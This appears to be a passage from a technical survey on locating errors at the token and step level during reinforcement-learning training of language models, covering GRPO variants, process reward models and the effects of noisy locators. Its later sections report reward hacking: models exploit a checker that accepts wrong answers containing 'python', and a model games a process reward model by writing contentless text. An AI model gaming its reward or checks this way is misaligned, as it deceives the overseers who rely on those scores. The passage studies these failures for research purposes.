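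Measuring the effect of a step takes less computation than measuring that of a token, but it still takes a lot. He and Li sampled 128 continuations per point for 30,000 steps written by a 1.7-billion-parameter model. By their formula, that many continuations guarantees at most a 5% risk of getting the sign wrong only if the effect is at least 24 percentage points. In failed solutions, the average step lowered the chance of success by 2.1 percentage points. The estimates were negative for 43% of these steps, positive for 30% and zero for the rest. The averages are reliable because they cover so many steps, but many of the individual signs could be noise.

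He and Li therefore looked for a substitute that they could compute at every step. They append the correct answer after each step and measure how much the step changed the probability that the model gives that answer. In failed solutions, this change had a correlation of 0.21 with the step's measured effect, where 1 is a perfect match. Using a stronger teacher's probabilities for the answer gave 0.13. The gap between the teacher's and the student's probabilities for the step itself, which on-policy distillation uses as its signal, gave 0.11. In successful solutions that last correlation was slightly negative, so steps that the teacher rated as more probable than the student did were, if anything, a little less useful. Noise in the measured effects lowers all these correlations, so the signals may locate bad steps better than they appear to.

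## What a wrong location does to the model

The damage from a wrong mark depends on the direction of the locator's error and on how training treats unmarked tokens. The same inaccurate locator can reduce the model's errors under one loss and increase them under another.

### False marks, missed errors and misplaced boundaries

When a locator marks a harmless token by mistake, the harm depends on the loss. Suppose it marks "of" in "The capital of Australia is Sydney.", where the model gave "of" a probability of 0.99. The negative likelihood loss at first pushes the token's logit down with a strength of only 0.01, while the unlikelihood loss pushes with a strength of 0.99. Targeted Negative Training sets the target probability of "of" to zero and multiplies the probability of every other token by 100, so a comma that had a probability of 0.004 gets a target of 0.4. This multiplier is larger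 when the model was more certain of the marked token, so mistakenly marking a token the model was sure of can give implausible tokens high targets.

If the locator misses an error, the bad token gets no penalty. The locator can also mark the right words but assign the wrong severity. In Training with Annotations, Zhang and colleagues weight major errors at 5, minor errors at 1 and minor punctuation errors at 0.1, so labeling a major error as minor removes four fifths of its penalty.

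Methods that cut a response at its first mistake can put the boundary in the wrong place. If the boundary is too early, the correct steps between it and the real mistake get false marks. If it is too late, the locator misses the mistake itself and marks only what follows. Suppose the first mistake is in step 5, and two of the eight responses in the group are correct. With the advantages from the earlier comparison of VPPO and Cliff, and ignoring the small change in the group's average, a boundary that is two steps off has these effects:

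| Boundary | Steps affected | VPPO | Cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps too early | 3 and 4, both correct | −0.44 instead of +0.06 | −0.79 instead of −0.22 |
| Two steps too late | 5 and 6, the mistake and what follows from it | +0.06 instead of −0.44 | −0.22 instead of −0.79 |

In this group, placing the boundary too late makes VPPO reinforce the mistake, while Cliff only penalizes it less. Placing the boundary too early is usually safer, because the few correct steps it penalizes would have been penalized by GRPO anyway.

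Training with Annotations also has a boundary, at the first mark. It treats unmarked tokens before that mark as good text and ignores unmarked tokens after it. Suppose a 40-token translation has errors at tokens 10 and 30. If the annotator misses the error at token 10, the model trains on the first 29 tokens as good text, including the error. If the annotator catches both errors but also falsely marks token 5, training penalizes that harmless token and ignores tokens 6 through 9, which it would otherwise have treated as good text.

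### A poor locator compared with no locator

At the error rate of the English-to-German data used for Training with Annotations, a 40-token response has roughly 4.4 bad tokens. A locator as inaccurate as Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a recall of 28.76% and a precision of 14.34%, would mark about 8.8 tokens, of which $0.2876 \times 4.4 \approx 1.3$ would be bad.

| | Uniform penalty | Locator |
|---|---|---|
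| Tokens penalized | 40 | 8.8 |
| Bad tokens penalized | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| Harmless tokens penalized | 35.6 | 7.6 |
| Harmless tokens per bad token | 8.1 | 6.0 |
| Bad tokens missed | 0 | 3.1 |

The locator leaves 28 harmless tokens unpenalized, mostly because it marks so few tokens. Marking 8.8 tokens at random would include 1.0 bad tokens on average, only 0.3 fewer than the locator does. If a developer multiplied the coefficient by about 3.5, the bad tokens together would get the same penalty as under the uniform method. The total penalty on harmless tokens would then be only 26% smaller than under that method, and it would fall on fewer of them, with each penalized about 3.5 times as heavily.

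This example combines an error rate measured over tokens in the training data with precision and recall measured over characters in a separate test. It illustrates the trade-off but doesn't measure the performance of any real training run.

### What training does with a missed error

If training ignores unmarked tokens, it doesn't directly change the probability of a missed error. If it keeps their probabilities close to the original model's, it preserves the error. If it treats them as good text, it reinforces the error. Suppose the model gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.3 and the locator missed it. Ordinary training, which treats the token as good text, then pushes its logit up with a gradient of size 0.7, more than twice the 0.3 with which the unlikelihood loss would have pushed it down.

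The same error may appear many times in a dataset, with the locator catching it only sometimes. Suppose every text in a fixed dataset that reaches "The capital of Australia is" continues with "Sydney", and the locator marks it in a share $r$ of them. If marked tokens get the unlikelihood loss and unmarked ones get ordinary training, the average loss at this position is

$$-r\log(1-p) - (1-r)\log p$$

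where $p$ is the probability of "Sydney". The minimum is at $p = 1 - r$, so the model learns to make the error as often as the locator misses it. With a recall of 28.76%, training would raise the probability from 0.3 to 0.71. The table gives the result of long training under each treatment, with forward KL for the targeted loss.

| Treatment of unmarked tokens | "Sydney" marked 29% of the time | "Sydney" never marked |
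|---|---|---|
| Ignored | Falls toward 0 | 0.30 |
| Held to the original model | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Trained as good text | 0.71 | Rises toward 1 |
| Trained as good text, marked errors weighted 5 | 0.33 | Rises toward 1 |

The table shows the position in isolation. Texts that contain the right answer would lower these probabilities, and updates at other positions would shift them. But under this kind of loss, low recall can make a method counterproductive even if every mark is correct. A larger weight on marked errors helps only with errors that the locator sometimes marks.

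Ignoring unmarked tokens looks best in the table, but it leaves the harmless ones unprotected. When Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi used negative likelihood or unlikelihood without any training on unmarked tokens, the model produced only disfluent text after a few steps. A safeguard for unmarked tokens preserves missed errors along with harmless tokens, because both are unmarked.

Preserving a model's errors during training can reduce its ability to solve problems. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026), a study of whether models report their own failures, kept the model close to a reference model on different parts of its responses during reinforcement learning. Doing so only on the failed reasoning, which made up 54% of the tokens, lowered the study's measure of solved problems by 0.064, about as much as doing so on the whole response. The other parts tested were much shorter, so the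 drop may be due partly to the amount of text constrained.

Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi warn that Targeted Negative Training can also make unmarked bad words more common if they are similar to the marked ones. This happens because the training target removes the marked word and rescales the probabilities of the remaining words. If a model gives two insults probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3 at the same position and the locator marks only the first, the target for the second is $0.3/0.6 = 0.5$. A missed error at a position where nothing is marked would keep its original probability.

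Developers can correct this later by marking the second insult too. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi point out that removing bad tokens from the target gives the same result in any order, so marking the second insult later leads to the same target as marking both at once. Ordinary training on good examples doesn't have this property.

### Errors inside successful responses

Most of the methods covered so far look for errors only in failed responses, so they miss errors in successful ones. A response can reach the correct answer despite a wrong step if the model later fixed that step or didn't need it. GRPO then gives the wrong step the same positive advantage as the rest of the response, which reinforces the error. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026) call this positive-credit contamination in *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*.

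In one study, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 marked local errors in successful responses that a 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote during its first 50 GRPO updates. The responses analyzed at each checkpoint contained between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens inside error spans. These counts show that the errors persisted, but not what share of the tokens they made up. *EP-GRPO* (2026) also reports that wrong tokens in correct responses often get positive advantages.

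The method that Lou and colleagues propose, TACO, reduces the credit of tokens that were far less likely than the model's typical choice at that position. With $p_t$ for the token's probability and $H_t$ for the entropy, the risk score is

$$r_t = \log\frac{\alpha}{p_t} - H_t$$

where $\alpha$ is 0.01. If the score is positive, the token's positive advantage gets the weight $1 - 0.9\,(1 - e^{-r_t})$, which never falls below 0.1. TACO leaves negative advantages alone.

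At an entropy of 0.3, only tokens with a probability below 0.0074 have a positive score, and a token with a probability of 0.0005 keeps about 16% of its credit. A wrong number that the model gave a probability of 0.02 would keep all of its credit. TACO should therefore mainly catch garbled text. This fits the example that Lou and colleagues show in most detail, in which the model broke into Korean and unrelated English words before solving a geometry problem correctly.

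TACO raised average scores on eight math and science tests by 2.2 to 3.2 points over GRPO on four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, averaged over three runs each. When Lou and colleagues trained the two smaller models for twice as long, GRPO's accuracy on AIME 2024 leveled off and then fell, while TACO's kept rising.

*ROSS* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly how training on the flawed parts of good responses harms the model. It takes successful responses that a model wrote earlier in its training and trains the finished model on them again. A judge model selects the parts worth imitating. The rest stays in the context but is excluded from the loss, so the model can learn to correct a mistake without learning to make it.

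On a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned from several teachers, the average over six tests was 58.40 before this extra training. Training on every token of the selected responses raised it to 58.49, and training only on the tokens the judge selected raised it to 62.20. Limiting training to those tokens therefore accounted for almost all of the gain, although it added only 0.7 points in a separate experiment on math alone. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of which tokens were used from the effect of how many, and not everything the judge excluded was wrong. In math, the main reason for excluding text was usually a mistake that the response later corrected, while in code it was usually redundant exploration.

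Unpunished errors can also spread. *EmbodyAgent* (2026) describes an agent that acts by writing and running code. When code failed, its error message stayed in the agent's context and influenced what the agent wrote next. Some runs succeeded despite repeated failures, and their positive advantages reinforced the faulty code along with the rest. In training rounds 11 to 20, fewer than five of 100 test episodes had such errors, but the number later reached 69.

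By round 64 it had fallen to 14, and the success rate had risen from around 35% to 84%. *EmbodyAgent* attributes this to a small penalty for each failed piece of code, and to limits on error loops and extremely long runs. The penalty lowered the reward for the whole run, so it required counting the errors but not identifying which tokens caused them.

### Cliff without answer checks

Cliff tests a worse locator in a full training run. Han and colleagues also trained a model without the automatic check on the teacher's own solution, so the teacher sometimes compared responses with a wrong solution. The table shows average math scores.

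| Student | Teacher | With the check | Without the check | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Strongest teacher | 65.66 | 64.90 | 61.68 |
| | Qwen3-32B | 64.62 | 62.69 | 61.68 |
| | Gemma3-27B | 63.70 | 62.35 | 61.68 |
| Phi-4-mini | Strongest teacher | 51.73 | 51.46 | 49.78 |
| | Qwen3-32B | 51.48 | 49.72 | 49.78 |
| | Gemma3-27B | 50.90 | 48.30 | 49.78 |

All six scores fell, by less than a point with the strongest teacher and by 1.3 to 2.6 points with the others. Qwen3-4B still did better than with GRPO. Phi-4-mini lost its advantage over GRPO with the Qwen teacher, and with the Gemma teacher it scored 1.5 points lower than with GRPO.

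These results fit how often the teachers were wrong. In Han and colleagues' test with 100 student responses, the strongest teacher's own solution was right for 93, compared with 65 for Qwen and 67 for Gemma. Without the check, roughly a third of the weaker teachers' comparisons could use a wrong solution.

But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a wrong location. Removing the check also removes Cliff's fallback to GRPO with verified outcomes, so the teacher alone decides whether a response is correct. When Han and colleagues gave Qwen wrong solutions, it judged only 60 of the 100 responses correctly. If a teacher rejects a correct response, Cliff looks for a first mistake where none exists and penalizes everything after the supposed mistake.

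To isolate the effect of location errors, an experiment would have to keep the verified outcomes and move only the boundary. The comparison with GRPO also puts unchecked Cliff at a disadvantage, because only GRPO had verified outcomes.

### Random marks and flipped verdicts

The cleanest experiment would start from accurate marks, flip a known share of them or move a boundary by a known distance, and train a model on each version. No one seems to have published this experiment for token-level penalties, but a few published experiments are similar.

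VPPO withholds reward from the last part of each valid prefix, which treats that part like the suffix, as setting the boundary too early would. This raised scores, which supports placing the boundary too early rather than too late, but only for methods that reward prefixes and so give models a reason to pad them.

Marking random tokens at a matched rate is more common. Lou and colleagues reduced the credit of randomly chosen tokens in successful responses, keeping the number of tokens and the size of the reductions the same as in TACO. The table shows average scores for the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

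| Credit in successful responses | Average over eight tests |
|---|---|
| Same for every token (GRPO) | 28.6 |
| Reduced for random tokens | 27.0 |
| Removed from the tokens TACO selects | 29.1 |
| Reduced for the tokens TACO selects | 31.7 |

Random selection scored 1.6 points lower than no selection. The gap is probably not just luck, since the GRPO score is a mean over three runs with a standard deviation of 0.3. Shuffled or random weights also scored below equal weights in the controls for DATC, MRTPO and GAW-PO. A locator that does no better than chance therefore seems worse than a uniform penalty of similar strength, probably because random weights make the updates noisier. However, sparing random tokens helped slightly in Deng and colleagues' single-update test.

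Removing all the credit from the selected tokens worked less well than reducing it. Some of those tokens were presumably harmless, and a partial reduction limits the harm from marking them by mistake. Lou and colleagues also report that performance fell early in training when they set $\alpha$ to 0.1, which marks many more tokens.

Researchers have studied wrong verdicts on whole responses in much more detail than wrong locations. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors by the programs and models that judge responses in reinforcement learning. They conclude that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. Random errors mostly slow learning. In one experiment they cite, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 72.0% on a math test with rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with none flipped. But an 8-billion-parameter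 Llama model collapsed with 30% flipped.

For random errors, the signal shrinks by the factor

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

where $\rho^+$ is the share of wrong responses that the checker accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of right ones that it rejects. The same formula can describe a locator, with the rates of false marks and missed errors in place of $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$. In the 40-token example, the locator marks 21% of the harmless tokens and misses 71% of the bad ones, so $J$ is about 0.08, where 1 is a perfect locator and 0 is a random one. This is only an analogy, since the results on learning speed concern verdicts on whole responses.

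Fine-grained noise may also do more harm than coarse noise. Gupta and Joshi report that flipping 10% of individual verdicts lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping every verdict in up to 15% of groups lowered it by less than 2. Errors in token marks are even finer-grained, but it is unknown whether the pattern holds for them.

### Errors a model can exploit

Random errors have no pattern for a model to learn, but if a judge reliably accepts a certain kind of bad response, training can reinforce that kind. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which training with a checker that also accepted wrong answers containing the word "python" reduced a model's accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a checker's error occurred only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

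A token locator's errors can be predictable. If it always marks a harmless word such as "wait" as a mistake, the model will learn to avoid the word, and perhaps the self-correction that tends to follow it. If it misses mistakes written in a confident, textbook style, the model can learn to make its mistakes in that style.

Some of these patterns come from how developers train process reward models. They often label a step automatically by how often continuations from that point succeed. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes how this method gives a wrong step a good label if the model later corrects it, and a correct step a bad label if the model later goes wrong. Correct steps that lead into a difficult part of a problem are therefore especially likely to be marked wrong.

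Random errors in these labels also make the reward model harder to train. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) derives their effect for a simple model that predicts whether a step is correct. If the true probability that a step is correct is $q$ and each label flips with probability $\eta$, the average squared gradient at the best possible parameters is proportional to

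$$(1-4\eta)\,q(1-q) + \eta$$

For a step with $q = 0.95$, this is 0.048 without flips and 0.129 when 10% of labels flip. Most of the gradient for such a step then comes from wrong labels.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested how easily a model can exploit process reward models. They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME problems, with a process reward model's score as the only reward. With one reward model, the score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With another, the score reached its maximum within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the model had learned to write a single introductory sentence with no mathematics, which made no claims and so contained no wrong step.

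Tiwari and colleagues tested what the first reward model had rewarded by rephrasing the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.64 to 0.47. It had been 0.25 before training, so 43% of the gain came from style. Rewards rose but answers didn't improve, which is clear evidence that the scores had stopped tracking correctness. The low accuracy alone is weaker evidence, because AIME problems are very hard for a model of this size.

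These attacks don't transfer directly to methods that use a process reward model only to place penalties. In VPPO, the reward model only splits responses whose final answer is wrong, so an empty response would still fail. A model could learn a style that makes the reward model place the boundary later, but its wrong responses would then earn only a partial reward in VPPO and no positive reward in Cliff's main experiments. Gupta and Joshi cite related evidence from a method that uses a process reward model only when every response in a group has failed. That method avoided the exploitation that occurred when the same kind of model supplied the whole reward.

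A locator can also get worse as training proceeds, because the trained model's mistakes change. Gupta and Joshi report that one judge without reference answers correctly rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. They compared fixed models outside reinforcement learning. If locators behave similarly, their accuracy before training overstates their accuracy near the end, so developers would need to measure it again on the model's latest responses.
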